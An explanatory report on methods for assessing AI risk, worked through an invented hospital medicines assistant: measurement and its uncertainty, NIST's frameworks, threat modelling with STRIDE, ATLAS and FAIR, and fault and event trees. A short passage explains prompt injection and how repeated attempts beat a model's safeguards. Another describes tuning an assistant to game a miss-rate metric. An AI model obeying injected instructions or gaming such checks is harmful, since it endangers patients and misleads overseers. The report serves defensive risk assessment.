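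Finally, the measurement depends on someone noticing the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to check, when a study reports no harms, how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the hospital's doctors spot only half of the missed cases, the upper bound doubles, and the hospital needs 60,000 conversations instead of 30,000 to establish the original bound.

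### NIST's Measure function

The Measure function of the AI RMF covers this work and has four categories and 22 subcategories. Under Measure 1, an organisation chooses its metrics, starting with the most significant risks, and records which risks it will not or cannot measure. People other than the system's front-line developers should take part in regular assessments. The hospital would therefore measure missed urgent cases before, say, spelling mistakes, and have doctors from outside the project read the transcripts.

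Measure 2 is the longest category, with thirteen subcategories. The hospital would document its test cases and tools, test under conditions similar to those of real use, and monitor the assistant once patients rely on it. It would also examine security, privacy, fairness (including the comparison by language) and environmental impact, among other things. One subcategory asks for a demonstration that the system is safe, that its remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and that it can "fail safely" when it operates beyond its knowledge limits. The hospital can use a count of misses to show that the miss rate is probably below a stated bound, and then compare that bound with its tolerance, though a count can never quite demonstrate safety. The last subcategory covers whether the tests work.

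Under Measure 3, staff track risks over time, including those that have no metric yet, and give patients a way to report problems and appeal results. Under Measure 4, they ask experts and users whether the measurements make sense where the system is used. For example, a nurse might point out that patients with a rash usually send a photograph, which the assistant cannot open.

NIST also calls for measures of uncertainty alongside the results. It does not say how many trials are enough or what miss rate is acceptable, so one hospital could follow the Measure function with 300 test conversations and another with 30,000.

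### Why the measurements go wrong

NIST lists seven difficulties in measuring AI risk, and the hospital would meet all of them. One comes from third parties, because the supplier might report unsafe answers per 1,000 test prompts, which nobody can convert into missed urgent cases per 10,000 conversations without knowing what the prompts were. Inscrutability adds to the difficulty, because the hospital can see that the assistant does badly in Arabic, but not whether the cause is the model's training data or a drug reference that lacks Arabic brand names. Without knowing the cause, it can't tell whether a correction for one drug will help with the next.

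The result also depends on when it is measured. The supplier tested the model before the hospital added its own drug reference and instructions, so even an identical test could give a different rate now. Other risks appear only once the assistant is in use. For example, patients might start asking it whether to stop taking antidepressants, and the count of missed urgent cases would not reflect this. Reviewers who read the transcripts could separately count anything alarming that fits no existing definition.

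Comparing an AI system with a human baseline is difficult because the two make different kinds of mistakes. A tired nurse may miss one case, while the assistant may miss every patient who uses a particular phrase until someone corrects it. Their worst weeks can therefore be very different even if their overall miss rates are equal. Nurses in a trial may also miss cases at a different rate than usual because they know that doctors will read their answers. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji comments on the ChatGPT Health test and another 2026 study of medical advice from language models. Ranji considers real-world triage the decisive test for such tools, and judged that human clinicians were still better at it.

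The two remaining difficulties, the gap between laboratory and real use and the lack of agreed metrics, have received more research.

### ARIA and testing in realistic settings

NIST has started to study the gap in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). Each application performed one or more of three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals around dietary needs, and planning travel. The tasks were harmless stand-ins. A spoiler, for instance, represented private or dangerous information that a system should withhold.

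NIST tested the applications in three ways. In model testing, it sent fixed prompts, such as a request for a Fourth of July barbecue that suits someone with a nut allergy. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for their own purposes, such as planning a meal they might cook. Trained annotators then judged the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) published scores from 0 to 10 for three pairs of application and task. A higher score means a higher risk that the output is invalid or unreliable.

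| Task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall (the highest of the three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, because each row is a different system doing a different job. Comparing the results within each row shows that fixed prompts made the travel and television applications look better than field use did, and the meal planner look much worse. So the hospital could not simply add a safety margin to its laboratory result, because it wouldn't know the direction of the error.

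*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) offers three possible explanations for the meal planner's results. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the application may handle single automated prompts poorly, or the prompts may not have resembled the way people plan meals. The field tests give some support to the first explanation, since users' own ratings gave the meal planner a score of 2.03, while annotators gave it 3.56. For the television task, however, users gave the higher score, 5.00 compared with 3.58 from annotators. Greenberg and colleagues also caution that the meal planner's high scores came from small samples.

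The pilot was small, with 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and its scores have no margins of error and are not rates of harm. If NIST had found no injuries among the 19 field testers, the upper bound on the injury rate would still have been about 15%. Annotators found it hard to judge even whether an application had broken one of its rules, which was the judgement closest to a count. In one tally of 964 annotations, they answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. The other 223 recorded no decision because of the answer to an earlier question.

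In August 2026, NIST released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a four-stage method for building tests around an organisation's own goals. In September, it published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations. Both documents explain how to test, and neither adds field results to those from the pilot.

### Proxies that people can game

After the trial, the hospital cannot pay doctors to read 160,000 transcripts a year. It will probably track something cheaper, such as patients' star ratings or the share of conversations that end without a call to the ward. Such proxies tend to become less accurate measures once people work to improve them, which economists call Goodhart's law. Patients may give five stars to a reassuring answer that is wrong, and a patient may not call the ward because they are satisfied or because they are unconscious.

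Direct counts can be gamed too. If the hospital paid its supplier for a low number of missed urgent cases, the supplier could tune the assistant to send everybody to the emergency department. This would eliminate missed cases but fill the department with people who have mild headaches. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers developers who have already adjusted a system to try to pass a test that allows no failures. The simplest defence is to report missed urgent cases and unnecessary referrals together, as the ChatGPT Health study did.

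*Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) lists properties that a good risk metric should have. It should give the same value for the same system whoever measures it, capture what people care about, and give different scores to two systems only when they differ meaningfully. It should also work across different types of model and improve when the system improves. The last requirement rules out some metrics that look sensible. For example, the assistant's miss rate in Arabic is seven times its rate in English, and the hospital might adopt this ratio as its measure of fairness. If the English miss rate doubled and the Arabic rate stayed the same, the ratio would fall to 3.5, although no patient would be better off. Piorkowski and colleagues counted more than 70 fairness metrics, so an organisation could choose one that makes its system look good.

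### Harms that resist counting

Some patients will feel fobbed off with a machine. Others may stop mentioning embarrassing symptoms, and over several years the nurses may lose practice at recognising urgent cases because they see fewer of them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls the slower changes second-order effects and argues that testers should look for them as well as faulty outputs. A three-month trial would end before most of these effects appeared.

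For harms such as loss of dignity, Srivastava's approach is to describe levels of the harm in words and estimate the probability of reaching a given level. The hospital might define a serious loss of trust as a patient avoiding its services for six months after using the assistant. Such cases can be counted, though they capture only part of what people mean by trust. Where even this is impossible, Srivastava allows a judgement specific to that kind of harm, accompanied by the evidence for it. Srivastava rejects scoring such harms out of 5 and averaging them with everything else, and also rejects putting a price on them so that they can be added to financial losses.

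Piorkowski and colleagues compare the two kinds of evidence to those a doctor gathers by asking how a patient feels and by ordering blood tests. The patient's answer helps the doctor decide which tests to order, and an odd result prompts more questions. The hospital could use interviews in the same way. Suppose its staff interview 30 patients, and 6 say they would not tell a chat window about bleeding. Staff should report this as 6 of 30 interviewees, not as 20% of patients, and explain how they chose the interviewees. They could then look for the same reluctance in the transcripts, for example by comparing how often patients mention bleeding to the assistant with how often they mention it on the telephone.

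The assessment should include findings that are never turned into counts. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers not to drop a risk because it is hard to measure, especially if the impact could be severe. It suggests using qualitative methods, such as human rights impact assessments and red teams, and planning to return to the risk later. Readers could mistake an empty cell in a table of numbers for a zero, so the hospital's report could have a separate entry for each such finding, with the evidence, any disagreement among the staff, and the decision the finding should affect.

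### Organisational facts as risk indicators

Many companies skip most of this work. A team rates the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two. Murphy and Matthews (2026) argue in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* that such ratings tend to be too low, because people are optimistic, stick close to the first number they hear, and know that a high rating may delay the launch. They propose replacing the guess with 64 factors that an assessor can check. To assess the risk of a biased result, for example, the team would record whether anyone has tested for bias, how diverse the affected population is, and how many such incidents have happened before.

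As a rule of thumb, a rating starts at 1 and rises by one for each relevant factor. In their example, about exposing sensitive data, a system has many users and holds data that is both very sensitive and very valuable, so its impact is at least 4. The team then calculates

risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5)

With a likelihood of 3, an impact of 4 and a control effectiveness of 3, the score is 4.8.

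Checking facts is better than guessing, and an auditor can repeat the checks. The formula is harder to defend. A control effectiveness of 5 gives a score of zero, although safeguards never remove all risk. Four factors already take a rating to its maximum, so a fifth makes no difference, however serious it is. The ratings only put things in order. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no unit. Srivastava forbids multiplying ratings of this sort.

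The hospital therefore cannot use the score of 4.8 to estimate how many patients to expect in intensive care. The factors could still be useful without the score. A team that had to record whether anyone had tested the assistant in Arabic would have found the gap before it showed up in the trial. Murphy and Matthews acknowledge that their framework still needs testing in real organisations, including to see whether it reduces incidents.

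## Threat-based assessment, which starts from an adversary

Threat-based assessment starts by asking who might attack or misuse a system, and how. The hospital can use it to prepare for an intruder who alters its drug reference. It can't measure this risk the way it counts missed urgent cases, because patients have emergencies every week but nobody has tried to alter the reference yet, and anyone who does will adapt to the defences they find.

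### The procedure

The assessor lists the assets worth protecting, the adversaries, their ways in, the existing defences and the possible losses. For the medicines assistant, the assets include patients' safety, their conversations, the drug reference and the model's instructions. The adversaries might include a gang that wants money and a former employee with a grudge. They could get in through the chat window, a stolen staff password or the company that supplies the drug reference. One existing defence is the pharmacist who checks doses. The possible losses range from an embarrassing screenshot to 200 injured patients. The assessor combines these entries into threats and then ranks the threats.

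People disagree about which list to write first. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends starting with assets, and warns that teams often under-protect abstract ones, such as users' trust and the correctness of answers. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes starting with attackers or with the software instead. Companies that sell widely used software find attackers hard to assess because each customer faces different ones. Shostack also found that advice to "think like an attacker" was meaningless to many engineers, and suggested that security experts try thinking like a professional chef to see why.

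### STRIDE

STRIDE starts with the software. In an internal Microsoft memo, *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) proposed its six categories of threat for every product team to look for. Microsoft's *STRIDE chart* (2007) pairs each category with the security property it violates. The questions in the table apply the six categories to the hospital.

| Category | Property at stake | What the hospital's assessor asks |
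|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Can someone pose as a pharmacist? |
| Tampering | Integrity | Can someone change the drug reference? |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Can someone change it and later deny having done so? |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Can someone read other patients' conversations? |
| Denial of service | Availability | Can someone put the assistant out of action? |
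| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Can a patient gain an administrator's powers? |

Microsoft used to have its engineers brainstorm threats, but found that they did better with more structure. The engineers now draw a diagram of the people, programs, stored data and data flows in a system, and mark the "trust boundaries" where privileges change. They then check each element for whichever of the six categories of threat usually apply to it. Spoofing and repudiation apply to people. Tampering, disclosure and denial of service apply to stored data and data flows, and all six categories apply to running programs.

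Even with this structure, beginners miss many threats. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, observed 57 master's students in computer science. In the main part of the study, ten teams analysed an online newspaper system. On average, 81% of the threats a team listed were valid, but the team found only 36% of those that two security experts considered applicable. One team found 53 and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more, and the students seemed unaware of how much they had missed. The experts took their list from STRIDE's catalogue, so even a perfect score would not have covered threats missing from the catalogue.

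### ATT&CK and ATLAS

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour. The catalogue has 14 tactics, which are objectives such as gaining access, moving to other machines or stealing data, and lists techniques for achieving each one. Assessors use it to work out what an attacker would have to accomplish and where defenders could notice or stop them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cautions that the tactics are not a fixed sequence, since attackers can skip, repeat or reorder them.

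With ATLAS, the assessor asks the same questions about attacks on AI systems, including the model itself. MITRE (2023) modelled it on ATT&CK and draws its entries from real attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. In one case study, an attack on a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority led to losses of more than $77 million. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with sixteen companies helped add or expand more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, and users can filter the entries to separate emerging threats from mature ones. But ATLAS does not show how often attacks happen, so the hospital cannot use it alone to estimate its own risk.

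### FAIR

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for estimating that frequency and the resulting loss. ISACA's *Case Study* of the telecoms company Swisscom gives FAIR's definition of risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". In its simplest form, the expected annual loss is

threat events per year × vulnerability × loss per event

The Center for Internet Security's *FAIR* defines a threat event as an attempt to attack, and vulnerability as the share of attempts that cause a loss. In an invented example, intruders try to alter the hospital's drug reference five times a year and succeed once in 5,000 attempts. The frequency of loss events is then 0.001 a year, which matches the probability in the hospital's original table of scenarios. If each success costs €2 million, the expected loss is €2,000 a year.

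The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) calls vulnerability "susceptibility" and divides it into the attacker's capability and the system's strength in resisting the attack. The frequency of attempts depends on how often attackers come across the system and how likely they are to act. Losses can be primary, such as the cost of responding to the attack, or secondary, such as fines and damage to reputation.

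The hospital can use this breakdown to see how a safeguard would help. A stronger login reduces vulnerability, while an alarm that detects changes within an hour reduces the loss per event. But the result covers the hospital's own loss, so a patient's ruined kidney counts only through costs such as treatment and compensation. The hospital would need to record the injury separately.

### What changes when the system is an AI model

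Conventional software usually gives the same output for the same input, so an engineer who blocks an attack can repeat it to confirm that it now fails. Microsoft points out that a generative model may respond differently each time. If a manipulative message gets past the assistant's safeguards on 2% of attempts, a single test would probably miss the weakness, but someone who sent the message 100 times would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. Anyone using FAIR therefore has to decide whether a threat event is one message or one person's whole campaign, because the vulnerability is 2% in the first case and 87% in the second.

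Attackers can also use ordinary language. Conventional software treats text from outsiders as data, but a language model receives that text in the same stream as its instructions, so it may follow instructions in a document it was only supposed to summarise. Security engineers call this prompt injection. On the hospital's STRIDE diagram, the arrow from the drug reference to the model is a data flow, so the usual categories are tampering, disclosure and denial of service. If the model can follow instructions in that data, whoever writes an entry may gain some of the model's powers, so the assessor has to consider elevation of privilege as well.

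Microsoft advises teams to treat every point where outside data can influence a model's prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default. It also assumes that a model will sometimes misunderstand what people intend, so it focuses on limiting the damage. For instance, a team might require a person to approve any irreversible action.

Microsoft also objects to ranking threats by multiplying impact by likelihood. In a global service, a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. Microsoft would therefore rank threats by impact and use likelihood to choose the response, with people handling rare failures and automatic controls handling frequent ones. The objection is good against likelihood per conversation but weaker against FAIR, which uses frequency per year. At 160,000 conversations a year, the hospital would have a one-in-a-million failure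 about once every six years.

### Classifying 133 incidents

FAIR sets out what to estimate about a threat but does not list the threats to an AI system. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) provides such a list, the AI System Threat Vector Taxonomy, with 53 sub-threats in nine domains: misuse, poisoning (corrupting a model or its training data), privacy, adversarial inputs, biases, unreliable outputs, drift (a loss of accuracy as the world changes), supply chain, and theft of intellectual property. Biases, unreliable outputs, and drift usually arise without an adversary, and Huwyler includes them because ATLAS largely leaves them out.

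Huwyler links the domains to five kinds of business loss: confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal and reputation. A privacy breach, for example, mainly causes confidentiality and legal losses, including data-protection fines. Huwyler aims to give engineers and board members a common vocabulary and a starting point for estimating losses in money.

To check the taxonomy, Huwyler classified 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, recorded between May and November 2025. Every incident fitted the taxonomy. Misuse accounted for 81, unreliable outputs for 36 and supply chain for 7.

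This shows that the domains are broad enough to hold the kinds of incident reported in those months. By the rule of three, finding no misfits among 133 incidents would put the upper bound on the share of similar incidents that fit no domain at about 2%. However, Huwyler had already used the same database to decide which sub-threats to prioritise, so this was not a fully independent test. Complete coverage is also easy to achieve with broad categories, since a single catch-all domain would cover every incident.

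A more demanding test would have two people classify the incidents separately and then compare their answers. Huwyler reports no second rater. Many incidents could fit more than one domain. If someone tricks a chatbot into revealing a patient's address, one rater might call it misuse and another a privacy breach, and they would then record different kinds of loss.

The test also provides little evidence for the finer categories. Only nine incidents are left for the other six domains, which contain 36 sub-threats. If each incident illustrates one sub-threat, at least 27 had no example. They may still be real dangers, since Huwyler suspects that companies do not disclose cases of bias and drift. For the same reason, the hospital should not conclude that 61% of its own incidents will be misuse. Huwyler's methods section also describes the results differently, naming unreliable outputs and biases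 as the most common failures and giving the period as 2019 to 2025.

### ThreatFinderAI and its user test

*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, a tool that helps users find the catalogue entries that matter for a particular system. The user chooses a main asset and a security goal, then draws the system with labelled symbols for parts such as training data and models. The software extracts the assets from the drawing and looks up matching threats in ATLAS and two other catalogues. The user keeps the relevant threats, selects defences, and can then estimate the remaining losses.

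To test ThreatFinderAI, four experts first analysed a platform for sharing clinical data and identified 44 threats. Seven people without security training then used the tool to analyse the same platform. The experts judged that four of the seven found all the relevant threats. These four were two data scientists, a pharmacist and a person with a software degree. Usability ratings ranged from 45 to 85 on a standard scale of 0 to 100.

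The two studies used different systems and measures, so this result can't be compared directly with the students' STRIDE results, though it looks much better. ThreatFinderAI contained 96 threats, including all 44 on the experts' list, so anyone who accepted every suggestion would have found all 44. Von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that users still have to discard less relevant threats, but they don't report how many irrelevant ones the participants kept. Nobody did the task without the tool for comparison. Still, the test suggests that a pharmacist could produce a useful first draft for an expert to shorten.

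Von der Assen and colleagues also used the tool with a law firm that was considering a language model for drafting letters. The firm estimated that it could lose customers up to five times in ten years, at up to 500,000 Swiss francs each time. These upper estimates give a total of 2.5 million francs, yet the tool's "pessimistic" figure, which is supposed to have a one-in-five chance of being exceeded, was 2.67 million. Such results are worth checking by hand. Von der Assen and colleagues say that nobody can prove the estimates correct, because so little data exists on AI risks.

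### Misuse against third parties

In all these examples, the adversary attacks an organisation's own system, whereas the poisoner uses a working assistant to harm a relative. A developer assessing this kind of misuse cannot list every possible victim's assets.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) instead builds each scenario from an actor, a target and a vector (a type of attack). For cyberattacks, the actors come from a five-level scale that runs from amateurs to the most capable states. The targets come from official American and British lists of critical sectors, such as healthcare and energy, and the vectors come from a study of real attempts to use AI in attacks. This makes 560 combinations, which matches five levels of actor multiplied by the sixteen sectors on the American list and seven types of attack.

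They first remove combinations that are implausible or have little precedent, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence sites. From the rest, they choose scenarios that reflect the main ways AI could help an attacker, which are to increase the attacker's ability, increase the number of attacks, and make new kinds of attack possible. In the companion report on cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues also drop near-duplicates and any scenario in which they expect AI to make a negligible difference. They group the sectors into broader types of target and replace single steps, such as phishing, with fuller descriptions of an attack. After several rounds with four cybersecurity experts, nine scenarios remained.

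| Actor level | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (amateurs) | Organisations with money or valuable data | Fraud by deceptive email |
| 2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Data theft and extortion |
| 2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Obtaining access to sell to other criminals |
| 3 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Overloading a service |
| 3 | Small companies | Ransomware |
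| 3 | Large companies | Ransomware |
| 4 | Small infrastructure facilities | Sabotage |
| 4 | Large infrastructure facilities | Sabotage |
| 5 (the most capable states) | Government, defence and communications | Espionage |

The two ransomware scenarios differ only in the size of the target, as do the two sabotage scenarios. This lets Murray and colleagues examine whether AI helps the same attackers attack larger and better-defended victims. They then build a numerical model of each scenario.

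The nine scenarios can't show how much of cybercrime AI makes worse, because Murray and colleagues kept only those in which they expected AI to help attackers. Their methodology paper also acknowledges a bias towards attacks that have been common in the past. Their example is an AI agent that attacks autonomous vehicles with an AI-driven worm, which this selection would probably miss because the actor, target and vector are all new. In December 2025 they wrote that the bias might be justified over the following twelve months, because new kinds of attack would probably be a small part of the risk. That period is nearly over, so the list needs to be reviewed.

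### Finding the step to defend

Including an adversary makes a scenario concrete enough to show where a defence would help. The intruder at the hospital has to obtain a staff password, reach the drug reference, alter it, and avoid notice until patients read the result. Every step must succeed, so the hospital can block whichever is cheapest, perhaps by comparing the reference with a clean copy every night.

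Defence is harder when an attacker has alternative routes. If an intruder can also get in through the supplier, stronger staff passwords achieve little. Kohnfelder and Garg warned that a system is typically no more secure than its weakest link. The nightly comparison would work against both routes because both end with an altered reference.

Shostack notes that threat modelling can seem remote from building software, and that it helped to record threats as bugs and defences as features, because developers already know how to handle both.

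### DREAD and the charge of subjectivity

Ranking the threats is more controversial. DREAD, which also began at Microsoft, rates each threat on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026) describes it as a complement to STRIDE, which finds threats but does not rank them. In one version, the assessor gives the threat a score such as 0, 5 or 10 in each category and averages the scores.

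Suppose two assessors at the hospital rate the threat to the drug reference, and both give it 10 for damage and 5 for reproducibility. One gives 5 for exploitability, 10 for affected users and 5 for discoverability, for an average of 7. The other gives 0, 5 and 0, for an average of 4. If another threat scores 5, the assessors will disagree about which to deal with first. Averaging can also give a high score to a threat that nobody could carry out. With 0 for exploitability and 10 in the other four categories, it would average 8, whereas in FAIR a vulnerability of zero makes the expected loss zero.

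Shostack criticises DREAD for adding numbers "without defining their scales", which can make a judgement look like a calculation. According to ISACA, Swisscom's security team had a similar complaint about coloured charts of likelihood and impact, because nobody could say what "high" meant.

David LeBlanc, who helped to popularise STRIDE and DREAD, defended STRIDE as useful though not rigorous, because it helps people focus a debate about a specific problem (quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Which Threat Risk Model Is Right for Your Organization?*). Shostack likewise claims only that Microsoft's methods are useful, not that they are right. This is a fair defence of a list of questions, but a weaker one of a score used to decide which threat gets funded, unless different assessors produce roughly the same ranking. The hospital could check for this agreement in an afternoon by having two people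 score the same threats separately.

Another reply is to replace graded scales with yes-or-no questions. *Graph of Effort* (Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß, 2025) does this to estimate how easily an attacker could use AI to exploit a known software flaw. For each of four attack stages, the assessor asks whether a ready-made AI tool exists, whether there is data to train one, and whether software could generate such data. The stage scores 0 if a tool exists and 3 if all the answers are no, and the flaw receives the lowest score of any stage. Two assessors are more likely to agree on these answers than on a grade for exploitability. But a flaw scores 0 whether ready-made tools exist for one stage or all four, and Mehra and colleagues say their design still needs empirical validation.

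The best reply is to accept that the estimates are subjective and express them in units that can be checked against later events. If the hospital's assessor estimates five attempts a year on the drug reference and the security logs show fifty, the assessor can correct the estimate. An exploitability score of 5 doesn't predict a number of attempts, so the logs could never show that the score was wrong.

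## Outcome-based assessment, which starts from a harm

Outcome-based assessment starts from a harm because different causes can produce the same injury. A patient might take ten times the right dose because an intruder altered the drug reference or because the model confused two drug names. The assessor names a harm that must not happen, works back to the conditions that could produce it, and ranks those conditions by how severe the harm would be and how likely they are to lead to it.

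The harm needs to be worded as a specific event whose causes the assessor can trace, such as "a patient takes a dangerous dose after reading the assistant's answer", rather than "the assistant is unsafe". For this event to happen, the assistant must have written the dangerous dose, the pharmacist who checks doses must have let it through, and the patient must have followed it. The assessor then asks how each of these could have happened, and continues until reaching events that somebody can prevent or whose likelihood somebody can estimate.

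### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram of this reasoning. The harm, or "top event", goes at the top with its causes underneath, and logic gates connect the levels. Under an AND gate, the upper event happens only if all the events below it happen. Under an OR gate, any one of them is enough. If the events are independent, meaning that one does not change the probability of another, the arithmetic is short:

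AND: *P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

OR: *P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)

The OR formula gives 1 minus the probability that none of the events happens. When the probabilities are small, the result is very close to their sum. The table shows a small tree for the hospital, with invented figures for each answer that mentions a dose.

| Event | Source of the figure | Probability per dose answer |
|---|---|---|
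| The model confuses two drug names | Estimate | 0.0010 |
| The model misreads the patient's age or weight | Estimate | 0.0008 |
| The drug reference gives a wrong dose | Estimate | 0.0002 |
| The assistant writes a dangerous dose | OR gate: any of the three events above | 0.0020 |
| The pharmacist misses it | Estimate | 0.01 |
| The patient follows it | Estimate | 0.5 |
| The patient takes a dangerous dose | AND gate: all of the three events above | 0.00001 |

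The result is 1 in 100,000. If the hospital sends 40,000 dose answers a year, it should expect 0.4 such patients a year, or one every two and a half years.

The hospital can also use the tree to compare safeguards. Ending all confusion between drug names would halve the risk. Halving the number of errors the pharmacist misses would also halve it, and may be much cheaper. Engineers also look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the harm. Each minimal cut set in this tree has three events: one cause of a wrong dose, a missed check, and a patient who follows the answer.

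### Failures with a shared cause

Now suppose the pharmacist checks doses against the same drug reference that the assistant uses. A wrong entry then produces a dangerous answer and also makes it look correct, so the pharmacist will miss nearly all errors of this kind. If the pharmacist misses all of them, the probability of the top event becomes

(0.0018 × 0.01 + 0.0002 × 1) × 0.5 = 0.000109

This is about eleven times the first estimate, or more than four patients a year. Wrong entries cause a tenth of the dangerous answers but more than nine-tenths of the harm. Giving the pharmacist a second reference book would therefore prevent more harm than a perfect model would.

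Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the example of two pumps that fail because somebody maintained both incorrectly. In the 1960s the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, hired a company to estimate the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident. Its estimates ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶ a year. The lower figure implies that a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe between accidents. The commission attributed the error to the difficulty of estimating common causes, and did not use the figures. The hospital could make the same mistake if it replaced the pharmacist with a second language model and multiplied the two error rates, because models trained on similar text may get the same drugs wrong.

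Khlaaf objects more broadly that fault trees do not suit AI at all. Engineers developed such methods for hardware, where parts wear out and break at random at measured rates. Software fails systematically, so a model that confuses two drugs for one patient will probably do so for the next patient who asks the same question. Jackson and colleagues add that language models can fail in ways that hide the error, and that nobody can easily inspect how they reach an answer. By contrast, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out to adapt fault trees and related methods to advanced AI.

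The objection rules out a fault tree of the model's inner workings. It is weaker against the hospital's tree, which treats the model as a single part and mostly covers the people and records around it. But the 0.001 figure for confused names must then be the share of patients' questions that lead the model to confuse names, and it holds only while patients keep asking a similar mix of questions.

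### Event trees

An event tree runs in the opposite direction. The assessor starts from a first event and asks, for each safeguard in turn, what happens if it works and if it fails. Suppose the supplier's updates introduce a dosing error about once every two years. The hospital's tests catch nine in ten of these errors before patients see them. Pharmacists notice four in five of the rest within a day, and the remaining errors last a week.

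| Do the tests catch it? | Do pharmacists notice within a day? | Frequency per year | Patients needing treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | – | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04 | 3 |
| No | No | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01 | 20 |

The last row is the dosing error from the hospital's original table of scenarios, where the figure of 0.01 had no explanation. Each row of an event tree is a scenario in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, with a likelihood and a consequence.

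The two trees work well together because a fault tree covers one harm and all its listed causes, while an event tree covers one cause and all its listed results, including harmless ones. The assessor can also use a fault tree to estimate the probability of a branch in an event tree, for instance by asking what would make the tests miss a dosing error.

### What the Reactor Safety Study showed

Both trees came to prominence through the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the trees' first large-scale application. The head of statistics at General Electric's plutonium reactors in Hanford had proposed the underlying idea in 1953, which was to break a disaster down into a chain of small malfunctions, estimate each one and combine the results. According to Bartel, the company concluded eight months later that it could not get realistic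 answers. Its staff struggled to imagine every path to failure, and its statisticians and engineers lacked each other's expertise.

According to the NRC, NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed fault trees by 1971 that engineers could apply to reactors, and Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission then led a three-year, $3 million study. The official who recruited Rasmussen was persuaded by the plan but still asked whether they dared attempt it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Many safety specialists thought there was too little data to calculate all the probabilities.

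The team of more than fifty people did this for two reactors. In an appendix, the NRC's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), they worked out what could follow from events such as a loss of coolant. They found that small coolant leaks mattered more than engineers had thought, and that the largest pipe breaks, which had dominated reactor design, mattered less. Serious accidents looked more frequent than people had expected, but most would do less damage than many had feared.

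The presentation of the results was less successful. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Poker odds are exact, whereas the study's estimates were very uncertain. In 1978 a review committee endorsed the method but found that the study had understated its uncertainty, was too optimistic about evacuations, and dealt poorly with fires, earthquakes and human error. The NRC withdrew its support for the executive summary in January 1979.

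Two months later, mechanical failures and operators' mistakes caused a small loss of coolant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and a reactor partly melted. The accident restored the study's reputation. It supported the study's ranking of small leaks above large ones, although one accident cannot confirm a probability. Engineers could act on that ranking even if the overall figure was far off.

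### The severity and likelihood matrix

Most organisations do not have fifty people and three years to spend on a risk assessment, so they often sort each hazard into a severity category and a likelihood category, then look up the combination in a matrix. The UK's National Risk Register, an example cited by Touzet and colleagues, plots pandemics and cyberattacks on one such matrix.

Khlaaf adapts the matrix in the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the military standard MIL-STD-882E. The current edition dates from September 2023, according to AcqNotes, a guide to American defence procurement. In the 2012 text, the highest severity category covers any death or a loss of at least $10 million, and the lowest covers injuries that cause no lost workdays and losses under $100,000. The probabilities below are the department's example values. A separate probability level covers hazards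 that engineers have eliminated.

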